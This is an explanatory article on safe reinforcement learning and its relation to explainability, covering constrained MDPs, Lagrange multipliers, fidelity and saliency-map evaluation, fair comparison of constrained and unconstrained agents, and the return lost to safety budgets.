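# Explanation quality and policy performance in safety-constrained reinforcement learning

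## Safe reinforcement learning and explanations: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving rewards. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on what the agent may do during training, after it, or both. Explainable reinforcement learning aims to make the agent's behaviour understandable to people. Engineers who put an agent into a car or a hospital usually need both. Some researchers have suggested that the two goals support each other, because an agent that keeps to explicit limits should be easier to explain, but it is about as plausible that the limits make its behaviour harder to explain.

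### States, actions, rewards and policies

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, uses a delivery drone as its running example. The drone has to bring a package to an address without hitting anything. At each moment it is in a *state*, which includes the information the agent uses to choose an *action*, such as position, wind and perhaps battery charge. In the article's simplified model, the city is a grid and the actions are north, east, south and west. The outcome of an action is uncertain. A drone that heads north may arrive in the next cell north, or a southwest wind may push it into the cell to the northeast, where there is a building.

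After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a number the designer has chosen to mark progress on the task. For example, the drone might earn 100 points for a delivery and lose one point a minute. The *return* is the total reward over an episode, here one flight. This sum is usually discounted, so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a number a little below one. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for just over a third of its original value. The *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, and it gives either one fixed action or a set of probabilities. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return, the average over many episodes. Many training methods also learn a *critic*, an estimate of the future reward that follows an action. This set-up, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action,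 is called a Markov decision process.

A table can hold the policy for a small grid, but a drone with cameras needs a neural network, and nobody can tell from the network's weights why the drone turned left. Nothing in the set-up rules out a dangerous route, either. If flying low over a playground saves two minutes, that route scores more points.

### Adding a limit

The standard way to write a safety limit into the problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to a 1999 book by the mathematician Eitan Altman. It adds a second signal, the *cost*, which counts safety violations separately from reward. The drone's cost might be 1 whenever it passes within five metres of a person and 0 otherwise. The designer also sets a budget, d. The agent's problem is then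 to find the policy with the highest expected return among all policies whose expected cost stays within the budget:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Here π is the policy, r and c are the reward and cost for taking action a_t in state s_t, and 𝔼 is the average over the episodes that the policy produces. From here on, "cost" refers only to c. The *price* of a constraint is the return or optimality lost, and the extra training data or computation needed, to satisfy it.

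Because the formula limits the average cost, a budget of one close approach per ten flights allows a flight with three, so long as enough other flights have none. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) count seven common forms of constraint in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and this one is the most popular. Stricter forms limit the total cost of every episode or the cost of every step. Two agents can both be called "constrained" even if one regularly breaks the rule, so readers of a safety claim should first find out which form the designers used.

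Limiting the average cost can also force the best policy to choose actions at random, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that takes one fixed action in each state. *ProSh* (2025), a paper on a method for enforcing cost limits, gives a small example with a cost budget of 0.5. The best policy within that budget takes two actions with equal probability and has an expected cost of exactly 0.5, with some episodes going over the budget and others staying under it.

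Many algorithms solve the problem with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight on cost. The agent trains on reward minus the weighted cost. The algorithm raises the weight when the agent's average cost exceeds the budget and lowers it when the average cost is below the budget. At the optimum, the multiplier is the extra return the agent would gain for each extra unit of budget.

A cost budget is one of four main ways to impose safety.

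- **A penalty in the reward:** the designer subtracts a fixed number of points for each violation and then trains the agent as usual.
- **A cost budget:** the designer caps expected cost, as in the CMDP, and the algorithm finds the weight that meets the cap.
- **A shield:** a component outside the policy blocks any action that it rates as too risky.
- **Worst-case training:** the algorithm looks for a robust policy, one that does as well as possible under the worst disturbance in a given set, such as the strongest gust the designer expects.

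These are different kinds of demand, rather than one demand at different strengths. In the *ProSh* example, a classic shield would block one of the two actions outright, and the agent could then never reach the best policy within the budget. Worst-case training, as Kushwaha and colleagues point out, deals with uncertainty about the environment, and it need not involve a separate limit on cost.

### Kinds of explanation

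*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and finds that researchers disagree on how to classify them, though two distinctions appear almost everywhere.

One distinction is between an interpretable policy and a *post hoc* explanation. A person can read an interpretable policy directly because it is a short list of rules, a decision tree or an equation. For example, a drone's rules might be to fly to the nearest charger if the battery is below a quarter, and otherwise to follow the river if the wind is strong. A post hoc explanation is built after training to describe a policy that nobody can read. It may be a set of scores for how much each input contributed to a choice, or a *surrogate*, a simpler model fitted to imitate the policy. Because a post hoc explanation can be wrong about the policy, its *fidelity*, how often it agrees with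 what the policy does, is very important. An interpretable policy doesn't raise that worry, since the person reads the policy itself.

Labels in the literature can hide this difference. Saulières uses the heading "interpretable policy" both for decision trees that control the agent and for surrogate trees that only imitate a neural network. Under that heading are 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a surrogate. A reader told that an agent "has an interpretable policy" should therefore ask which kind is meant.

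Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as why a drone turned east when north was shorter. A global explanation describes the whole strategy, such as keeping to the river in strong wind and otherwise flying straight. An accident investigator mostly needs local explanations, while an official who has to approve a fleet needs global ones. *TREX* (2026) gives counterfactual methods as an example of local explanation. These methods model an alternative to explain why the agent did not choose it. Scope is independent of whether the policy is readable. In a short decision tree, the path that applies to the current state is a local explanation and the whole tree is a global one, while a neural network needs a separate post hoc method for each.

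### Why a constraint might help

The hopeful hypothesis is based on the fact that a constraint provides a stated reason for an agent's behavior. A single reward combines everything into one number, which doesn't show whether a drone detoured around a playground for safety or for some other reason. When cost is a separate signal, an explanation can refer to it, for example by stating that the direct route would bring the drone too close to people too often. In *xSRL*, a method for explaining agents under safety constraints, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) use this separation to label each action in a summary of the policy as driven by the task or by safety.

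A budget is also easier to understand than a penalty weight. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Roy, Girgis and colleagues trained a video-game character to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and almost never running out of energy. They first tried penalties, with seven possible weights for each requirement. With only the marker requirement, many of the weights worked. With two requirements, 2 of 49 training runs produced a good policy that met both. With all three, none of the 343 runs did. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), an influential early paper on training under cost budgets, reports similar sensitivity to the weight in a simulated walking task, where a weight of 1 led to massive violations and a weight of 5 led to policies that never learned to earn any reward.

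Roy and colleagues therefore had the designer set how often each behaviour may occur, as a share of time steps, and left the weights to the algorithm. A manager or a court can follow "on lava at most 1% of the time", but not "lava weight 2.0". *Position* (2025), a paper on deep learning in general, similarly advises reserving penalties for preferences and using constraints for requirements that nobody may trade away. But this makes only the designer's instruction readable. The learned policy is still a neural network, and the threshold describes its behaviour only if training succeeded and the limit was binding.

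A constraint may also help because it removes options. If a shield blocks north and east, the question "why not north?" has an answer that does not depend on the policy, and only two actions remain to compare. A budget on average cost does not help in this way, because it forbids no particular action. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2024) builds the policy itself out of constraints. Its agent moves across a plane towards a target while avoiding obstacles and keeping its battery above 20%. The policy begins with an unrestricted distribution of possible moves. One transformation squeezes that distribution into the moves that keep the battery safe, and another into the moves that avoid a collision. A person can inspect the result after each transformation to see what each constraint did. The designers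 have to know the constraints well enough to write the transformations by hand, and they assume that each set of allowed moves is convex, roughly a region without dents or holes. The paper tests the method only as a proof of concept in one simple environment.

Finally, a constraint can narrow the range of states an agent visits. A shielded drone stays out of alleys where the wind could blow it into a wall, so an explanation of its strategy need not cover its behavior there. A surrogate tree might then need fewer branches. This is the most speculative part of the argument. It could fail if the best route runs along the edge of the permitted region, because the agent would then spend its time where small differences in position change the right action.

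### Why a constraint might hurt

The pessimistic hypothesis starts from the second objective. Each choice now reflects estimates of future reward and future cost and the weight between them, which the algorithm kept changing during training. An explanation such as "this route is faster" is therefore incomplete. It can even be false to say that a drone turned away from a crowd because it had used up its allowance of close approaches. The theory of CMDPs guarantees that there is an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. A drone with such a policy behaves the same after three close approaches as after none, unless the designer includes the cost so far in the state. The budget applies to the average over all flights, so it shaped the policy as a whole but does not explain why the drone turned on this flight.

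Constraints also produce behaviour that looks odd from outside. Somebody who sees the drone swing wide around an empty garden may think it is faulty, because the risk it avoids is probabilistic and not visible. Policies that choose actions at random look even odder. In the *ProSh* example, two episodes can begin in the same state and go different ways, and the only accurate local explanation is that the difference was due to chance.

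Safety mechanisms can also make the system harder to understand. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that a shield is typically a large lookup table that lists the allowed actions for each state without explaining why they are allowed. They find the shield almost as hard to understand as the policy, and they worry about the "combined opacity" of the two. Adding a cost budget usually means training another neural network, a cost critic, and doesn't make the policy any simpler. Rietz and colleagues are optimistic about constraints in general, but they too object that ordinary constrained training still produces one large network that is hard to inspect.

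### Hypotheses, not findings

Neither argument is conclusive by itself, since the effects involved could be large, small or absent in a given agent. Shefin and colleagues make a separate claim in their paper, which is subtitled "Safety as a Product of Explainability". They hypothesise that good explanations let developers find and repair unsafe behaviour, which could be true even if constraints did nothing to make agents easier to explain.

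Claims that safety and explanation go together sometimes rest on very little evidence. Mishra, Vi and colleagues (2025) present *SafeRL-Lite*, a software library for building agents that are both constrained and explainable. They trained one agent for 200 episodes on CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves to keep a pole upright, and limited the cart's speed. They used SHAP, a post hoc method that divides a prediction among its inputs, to score how much each input contributed to the agent's estimates. They conclude that there is a "deep synergy between safety and interpretability" because violations fell over training while the scores settled down. But they report no agent trained without the speed limit, and such scores could be expected to settle as any agent finishes learning. The pole's angle had the highest mean score, 0.416, as one would also expect in an agent trained without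 a speed limit. Cart velocity, the only constrained quantity, came third at 0.192.

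## Measuring explanation quality and comparing agents fairly

Mishra and colleagues took it as a good sign that their agent's SHAP scores stabilized during training. Stable scores show that an explanation has stopped changing, but it may still be wrong about the policy or too long to read. Researchers measure stability, accuracy and length separately, and a method can do well on one and badly on another. Many papers don't compare their method with others. Of the 238 papers on explainable reinforcement learning that Saulières counted, 55 make such a comparison and 55 include a user study.

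### Fidelity

For a surrogate e, a policy π and a set of states D, fidelity is the share of those states in which the two choose the same action,

$$F_D(e,\pi) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[e(s) = \pi(s)\big]$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they differ. To compute it, a researcher runs the agent, records the states, feeds each one to the surrogate and counts the matches.

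A surrogate can have high fidelity and still explain very little. If a drone flies north in nine states out of ten, the rule "always fly north" has a fidelity of 90%, so a surrogate's fidelity should be compared with that of the best single-action rule. A surrogate can also match the policy's action for the wrong reason. In *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, Stefanowski (2026) describes experiments by Guidotti in which rule-based explainers failed to recover all the features in the true rules as the number of features grew, and warns that a focus on high fidelity can therefore mislead.

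Random choice produces the opposite error. A surrogate that has learned the *ProSh* policy's even odds exactly, and draws its own action from them, will match the policy's action only half the time. An agent could therefore look hard to explain merely because its budget made it randomise. Comparing the action probabilities avoids this. The measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, which is 0 for a perfect surrogate.

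Fidelity means something different for methods that score how much each input mattered. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes a test in which researchers remove the features or states that the explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls. A large fall counts as high fidelity. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for such methods, measures changes in the policy's output instead. It masks the features marked as important, which should change the action, and then the features marked as unimportant, which should not. It also changes each group of features slightly and records how far the output moves.

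The weakness of masking is that a masked input may describe an impossible situation, such as a drone with no altitude and a strong climb rate, so training never shaped the policy's response to it. A reader who finds "fidelity 80%" in a paper needs to know which of the two tests produced the number, because a surrogate's rate of agreement and a fall in performance are not comparable.

### Size, stability and coverage

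For a decision tree, size usually means depth (the longest chain of questions) and the number of leaves (the possible endings). Other explanations need other counts, such as the number of rules or highlighted features, and there is no way to convert between these counts to compare a ten-leaf tree with a heatmap. Some papers use inference time and memory as proxies for readability, but these are even less related to how people read an explanation than size is.

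Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, show that the number of leaves is an incomplete measure of explanation quality. Participants saw a 20-by-20 maze and a decision tree of the agent's policy, and predicted the agent's move from a marked square. All the trees matched the policy in at least 99% of sampled states, so differences in fidelity did not affect the comparison. Small trees had depth 3 and four or five leaves, and large ones had depth 5 and nine or ten leaves. Some trees were complete, while others were contrastive, with leaves that referred participants to a simple policy they had memorised wherever the agent did the same as that policy.

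When both trees were large, people answered significantly faster with the complete tree than with the contrastive one. They were not significantly faster with a small contrastive tree than with a complete tree that had about twice as many leaves, probably because they also had to recall the other policy. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 92% and did not differ significantly between conditions, so a study that recorded only accuracy would have missed the difference in speed. The researchers excluded 36 of the 87 participants because they could not answer the practice questions correctly within two tries, so even trees this small were too difficult for many people with so little training.

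Stability concerns what happens to an explanation when the state changes slightly. If E(s) is the list of feature scores for state s, a common measure is

$$\max_{s' \in N(s)} \frac{\lVert E(s)-E(s')\rVert \,/\, \lVert E(s)\rVert}{\lVert s-s'\rVert \,/\, \lVert s\rVert}$$

where N(s) holds nearby states in which the policy takes the same action. This is the largest relative change in the explanation per unit of relative change in the state, and lower is better. The condition about the same action matters, because an explanation ought to change at the point where the drone stops going straight and starts to turn. An explanation that never changes at all gets a perfect score, so stability is worth reporting only next to fidelity.

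Coverage is the share of decisions for which a method produces any explanation. Measuring it helps identify methods that achieve higher fidelity by explaining only easy cases. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method that trains small models alongside the policy to estimate the influence of different sources of reward. It reports that these models together agreed with the policy 83% of the time in critical states, where at least one model's output passed a threshold, and that these states covered at least 20% of the environment. At 20% coverage, the method accounts correctly for about 17% of the environment (0.83 × 0.20). Coverage does not measure whether the explained decisions are the ones people need explained. A method that covers only 20% of states may be very useful if the crashes happen in those states, but useless otherwise.

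### What people can predict

None of these numbers involves a person. The most direct human measure is the share of questions about the agent that people answer correctly after reading the explanation. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, compare several kinds of question:

- **The agent's next action.** This is easy to check in any environment, but the answer may be easy to guess, and knowing one action explains little about an episode of a thousand.
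- **The agent's goal.** Researchers train several agents on different rewards and ask which one they are showing. This tests understanding of long-run behaviour, at the price of training all those agents.
- **The change to the state that would alter the action.** The answer is easy to verify, although finding the smallest such change can take a lot of computation.

Each question also rules out some explanations, since one that states the next action or the goal gives away the answer.

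Explanations sometimes help people predict what an agent will do. In an experiment in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants predicted an agent's next action, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times as high with the paper's method as with no explanation or with explanations from two simpler automatic methods. Accuracy with the paper's method did not differ significantly from accuracy with explanations by human experts.

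Results for identifying an agent's goal are less encouraging. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four agents to play the Atari game Ms. Pacman with different goals: eat dots, eat energy pills and ghosts, survive, or lose a life quickly. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which of the four goals the agent had. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

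| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent acting from a similar state in its training | 53.0% |
| Summary of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence that names the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

Much of the reward summary's advantage over chance came from the agent that tried to die, which people could identify by the minus sign because no other agent had negative rewards. When people saw the sentence that named the next action, they chose "survive" and "eat dots" far more often than the other goals, perhaps because they expect a player to want those things. A control group that sees no explanation reveals the effect of such prior beliefs, which a comparison with random guessing does not.

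People's ratings of how easy the task was and how well they understood the explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. With the next-action sentence, greater confidence was associated with lower accuracy. Questionnaires about satisfaction or trust are therefore poor substitutes for questions that have right answers.

### Why saliency maps proved weak evidence

A saliency map highlights the inputs that mattered to a choice. One common method blurs or masks a small patch of the game screen, measures how much the network's output changes, and colours the patch accordingly. The maps look convincing, and for several years researchers used them to give informal accounts of what game-playing agents had learned.

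In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about an agent's behaviour. Those 11 papers made 46 claims. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but researchers had tested only three of these with further evidence. No experiment could disprove some of the claims, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

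They then tested three of their own hypotheses on two Atari games, using versions that let them alter the game itself instead of the pixels.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows. Saliency maps often highlight the tunnel, but this was not good evidence that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, because the brightness depended heavily on location. If the agent were aiming, the bright patch should have moved with the tunnel when researchers shifted the bricks sideways. The patch faded when they shifted the bricks to the left and grew stronger when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern.

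In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the score was often as bright as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues reset the score, froze it, replaced it with random numbers and made it count down. Each change lowered the agent's reward by a different amount, but the saliency on the score hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.04 and 0.27. In the last test, they moved enemies closer to and further from the player to check whether the agent watched for close ones. Distance had almost no effect on the enemies' saliency.

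Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot confirm them. Their tests showed that a plausible map can accompany a false explanation, but covered only two games and one arbitrarily chosen type of agent, so they do not show that every saliency map misleads. Since then, the burden of proof has been on anyone who offers a map as an explanation.

Later work has either quantified saliency maps or built test cases with known answers. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes the first approach, tracking how an agent's attention, as estimated by a saliency method, develops over training. This makes runs comparable, but any errors in the saliency maps carry over into the measurements. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) takes the second approach. It points out that nobody can check a heatmap of a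 deep network against the network's true reasons, because nobody knows them, and offers a simulated Atari console with fully known workings to check explanations against. A method that passes this check could still fail on a trained agent, but there is little reason to trust a method that fails it.

### Exact measures for a single decision

Surrogates and saliency maps both give approximate explanations. For small problems, *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) gives exact explanations of policies that take one fixed action in each state. The method only needs to query the policy, and it produces two things for a decision in a starting state s₀.

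The *robustness region* is the set of states, connected to s₀ by small steps, in which the action stays the same. A *minimal counterfactual* is a state with a different action that lies as close to s₀ as possible. Both depend on a distance between states. The user describes a state as a list of variables, and the distance adds up the differences in the numerical ones and counts the categorical ones that differ:

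$$d(s,s') = \sum_{j \in \text{numerical}} |x_j - x'_j| \;+\; \sum_{j \in \text{categorical}} \mathbf{1}[x_j \neq x'_j]$$

Taxi is a standard exercise in which a taxi on a small grid picks up a passenger and delivers them. Moving the taxi by one cell counts as a change of 1, and so does moving the passenger to another landmark.

The algorithm searches outwards from s₀ one step at a time. It adds each state with the original action to the region, then checks that state's neighbours. It adds each state with a different action to the boundary and does not search beyond it. When no states remain to check, the region is complete and the nearest boundary states are the minimal counterfactuals. The search cannot miss a nearer one, because every earlier state on the shortest path to the nearest counterfactual is closer to s₀, so it must have the original action and lie in the region.

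Elashkin and Grumberg compared an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained agent on Taxi. In one state, the taxi was on the passenger's square, so the right action was to pick the passenger up. The untrained agent drove north into a wall, and its region held 9 states with no evident connection. The half-trained and fully trained agents both chose the pickup, with regions of 3 states that differed only in the passenger's destination, which does not matter for a pickup. Moving the taxi or the passenger by one step changed the action. In another state, the taxi had to drive south to reach the passenger. The half-trained agent wrongly went north, with a region of 1 state, while the fully trained agent went south, with a region of 125.

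So the regions for precise actions shrank with training, while those for general driving grew. A larger region is therefore not always better. A region of three states is a sign of competence at a pickup but would be a sign of trouble on an open road. In a second environment, a small empty room, the researchers found that a trained agent's choice to move forward had a region of 2 states in one position and 16 in another. They interpreted the smaller region as a sign of brittleness, based on their knowledge of the task.

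All of this comes from a few hand-picked states, and none of the agents had a safety constraint. The method's search also takes longer as regions grow, so large problems need a shortened version that stops after finding the nearest counterfactuals. Poorly chosen variables, such as raw pixels, give unhelpful answers. The definitions don't cover a policy that meets its cost budget by randomizing its actions, unless the researcher replaces it with its most likely action in each state, which makes it a slightly different policy.

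One advantage of the regions for comparing agents is that, unlike fidelity in its usual form, the result does not depend on which states the agent usually visits. The researcher picks the starting state and the algorithm varies it.

### How the mix of states distorts a comparison

Fidelity is an average over states, and *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* (2020) asks which states to use. They could be the states the original agent visits or the states the surrogate visits when it is in control. The two sets can differ because one small error by a surrogate flying a drone can take it off the route and into places the original never went. The same problem arises when comparing two agents, and it is more serious when one has a safety constraint, because the constraint is often meant to change where the agent goes.

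Suppose a surrogate agrees with the agent it explains in 95% of calm states and 70% of states near hazards. An agent that spends 40% of its time near hazards gets a fidelity score of 0.60 × 95 + 0.40 × 70 = 85%. A constrained agent that spends 5% of its time there gets 0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 70 = 93.75%. Fidelity seems to have risen by almost nine points, but the surrogate is no more accurate in either kind of state.

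Scoring both agents on the same set of states fixes this. The table uses a set with equal numbers of calm and hazardous states. It also includes a constrained agent that is harder to explain in both kinds of state.

| Agent | Fidelity, calm | Fidelity, near hazards | Time near hazards | Score on own states | Score on shared states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 95% | 70% | 40% | 85% | 82.5% |
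| Constrained | 95% | 70% | 5% | 93.75% | 82.5% |
| Constrained, harder to explain | 90% | 50% | 5% | 88% | 70% |

The apparent gain disappears on the shared states. The agent in the bottom row scores higher than the unconstrained agent on its own states (88% versus 85%), even though its explanations are worse everywhere.

A researcher can also split the difference between the two agents' scores into its sources. Let w be the share of time an agent spends in each group of states g, and f the fidelity in that group, with C for the constrained agent and U for the unconstrained one:

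$$F_C - F_U = \sum_g (w^C_g - w^U_g)\, f^U_g \;+\; \sum_g w^C_g\, (f^C_g - f^U_g)$$

The left-hand sum measures the effect of the different mix of states, and the right-hand sum measures the effect of better or worse explanations within each group. They are 8.75 and 0 points for the middle row of the table, and 8.75 and −5.75 points for the bottom row.

An operator can still use the score on an agent's own states to see how often an explanation will be right on a normal day, so Rieder and colleagues have good reason to plan compact explanations for the states that a policy visits most. But the score cannot show that a constraint made the policy easier to explain.

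Shefin and colleagues measured how often their explanation graphs predicted the agent's action over about 2,000 steps of simulated play per agent. The graph for the original agent was right 63.4% of the time, compared with 31.7% to 34.25% for three versions with safety patches. These fidelity scores suggest a large loss of explainability, but people in the same paper's user study answered more questions correctly about patched agents than about unpatched ones under attack. Each agent generated its own states, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the drop comes from policies that are harder to predict and how much from different situations.

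If new runs are impossible, reweighting the old data can help. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) weights samples to correct a similar mismatch, which arises from training explanation models on stored data from earlier versions of a policy. It warns that the estimates become poor for states that are rare in the stored data. In the example above, about 100 of 2,000 steps from the constrained agent would be near hazards. Each would have to count eight times to match the unconstrained agent's mix, so a few unusual states could move the result. New runs that start both agents in hazardous states give better data.

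### Designing a fair test

To test fairly whether a constraint improves explanation quality, researchers should change only the constraint. The constrained and unconstrained agents need the same environment, reward, network and amount of training. The explanation method and its settings must match too, including the maximum surrogate size, because a surrogate with twenty leaves will nearly always have higher fidelity than one with five. Researchers should also fit both surrogates on data from the same shared states. Otherwise, the constrained agent's surrogate will do badly near hazards simply because it had few examples there.

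The shared set could combine equal numbers of states from each agent's play, with results reported separately for calm and hazardous states. It should leave out states that neither agent can reach, because a network's behaviour there is arbitrary and a poor score would be uninformative.

Training is random, and two runs with the same settings can produce quite different policies. Researchers therefore need to train several agents for each setting, each from a different random seed, and treat each agent as one data point. Sampling more states from one agent measures that agent more precisely but gives no information about other agents. Shefin and colleagues averaged over five graphs for each agent, which shows how much the graph-building varies but not how much the training does.

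Several cost budgets are also necessary. As a check, one should be so loose that it never binds, and the agent trained under it should score about the same as the unconstrained agent. If it does not, something other than the cost limit is affecting the result, perhaps the extra cost critic or the changing Lagrange multiplier. Tighter budgets show whether explanation quality changes steadily, suddenly or not at all.

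Agents should be compared on a frontier of return, safety cost and explanation quality. An agent is on the frontier if no other agent does at least as well on all three and better on at least one. Combining the three into one number hides too much, and so does a ratio of safety gained to return lost, which leaves out explanation quality. The comparison needs return because the easiest agent to explain is one that does nothing. A drone that never takes off has no close approaches, and a decision tree with a single leaf describes its policy with 100% fidelity. A very tight cost budget can push an agent towards that kind of policy, which would look like a success if only fidelity were reported.

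A test with people also needs a control group that sees no explanation. Participants in both groups should answer questions about both agents on the same states. A constrained agent may already behave as people expect, for example by keeping well away from walls, and they would then predict it well without an explanation. The effect of the explanation is the improvement over the control group, and the claim that a constraint makes explanations work better requires a larger improvement for the constrained agent than for the unconstrained one.

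## What a safety constraint takes in return and training data

In a fair test, a constrained agent usually earns less return than an unconstrained one, for two reasons. Some of the return is out of reach for any policy that stays within the safety budget. The agent misses the rest because the algorithm learned poorly under the constraint, often by becoming too cautious. Only the first loss is inherent to the safety requirement, but benchmark scores combine the two.

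### When a budget lowers the best return

A budget removes policies from consideration and adds none. The best policy that remains can match the best policy overall, but it can't beat it. Writing R(π) for a policy's expected return and C(π) for its expected cost,

$$\max_{\pi:\; C(\pi)\le d} R(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{\pi} R(\pi)$$

A safety constraint doesn't lower the highest achievable return if some policy with that return already keeps its cost within the budget. For example, if a drone's fastest route already avoids a playground, a rule against flying over playgrounds doesn't reduce its return, and it would be wrong to explain the route by citing the rule.

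The inequality applies to the best possible policies, so a trained constrained agent can still outscore an unconstrained one in an experiment. When that happens, the unconstrained agent has not found its best policy.

Suppose a drone can take a short route, which returns 10 with an expected cost of 0.5, or a long route, which returns 6 with a cost of 0. Without a budget, it always takes the short route. Now suppose the budget is 0.1, or one close approach per ten flights. If the drone takes the short route on a share p of its flights, its expected return is 6 + 4p and its expected cost is 0.5p, so p can be at most 0.2. The best policy therefore takes the short route on one flight in five and returns 6.8, which is 3.2 less than without the constraint.

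### The multiplier as an exchange rate

The Lagrangian combines return and cost in one score:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The bracket is the amount by which the policy exceeds its budget, and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The agent looks for the policy with the highest score, while the algorithm looks for the λ ≥ 0 that minimizes this highest score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as often the most practical way to train a constrained policy.

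With a budget of 0.1, the short route scores 10 − 0.4λ and the long route scores 6 + 0.1λ. If λ is 5, the short route scores higher, with 8. If λ is 10, the long route scores higher, with 7. At λ = 8 both score 6.8. This is the lowest value the higher score can take, and it equals the return of the best policy within the budget.

The multiplier of 8 is the return gained per unit of additional cost. Moving all flights from the long route to the short one adds 4 to the return and 0.5 to the cost, and 4 divided by 0.5 is 8. If the designer loosens the budget from 0.1 to 0.11, the drone can take the short route on 22% of flights and the return rises by 0.08. Once the budget passes 0.5, loosening it further gains nothing and the multiplier is 0. In larger problems the multiplier usually falls in several steps as the budget loosens, because the agent first uses the budget where it gains the most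 return.

An operator can use this number to judge the budget. A multiplier of 8 means the drone gives up eight points of return for each close approach it avoids. If the operator thinks a close approach is much worse than that, the budget is too loose. The number is reliable only for a policy close to the optimum, because the algorithm keeps changing the multiplier during training. It is also a single rate for the whole policy, which is not enough if a designer sets a separate limit for every state, as *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

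The example also shows a weakness of fixed penalties. With a penalty weight below 8, the agent always takes the short route and uses five times the budget. With a weight above 8, it always takes the long route. At exactly 8 it has no preference among mixtures of the two routes, so no fixed weight will lead it to choose the short route one time in five. Roy and colleagues had a different problem with their video-game character, for which good weights existed but were hard to find.

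### Why the best policy may need chance

The best policy in a CMDP may have to choose actions at random, as in the *ProSh* example. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) cites Altman's 1999 book for this result.

The reason is clear on a graph that plots each policy as a point, with its cost on the horizontal axis and its return on the vertical axis. The points form a region whose corners are deterministic policies, and mixtures of those policies fill in the rest. Without a budget, the highest point is a corner. A budget is a vertical line that rules out everything to its right. The highest remaining point usually lies where that line crosses an edge between two corners, so it is a mixture of two policies. In the example, the corners are (0, 6) and (0.5, 10), and the line at 0.1 crosses the edge between them at a return of 6.8.

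If the designer bans chance, the drone has to take the long route every time and returns 6. A rule with no coin flip therefore has a price of 0.8, on top of the 3.2 for the constraint. The price of the ban depends on the budget:

| Cost budget | Flights on the short route | Best return | Best return without chance | Price of banning chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 6.8 | 6 | 0.8 |
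| 0.25 | 50% | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 9.2 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 or more | 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Randomness makes a policy harder to explain, but it may affect very few decisions. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2015), a text on stochastic approximation, the best policy in a CMDP with L constraints needs to randomise in at most L states. With a single budget, the drone might choose at random at one junction and act predictably everywhere else. An explainer could describe that junction separately and use ordinary methods for the other states. Agents with neural networks often randomise in far more states, because many algorithms explore by taking random actions.

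Some designers will want to rule out randomized policies anyway. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. The best randomized policy under an average budget can be found efficiently, but finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. The paper offers an algorithm that comes as close to the best deterministic policy as the designer likes, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

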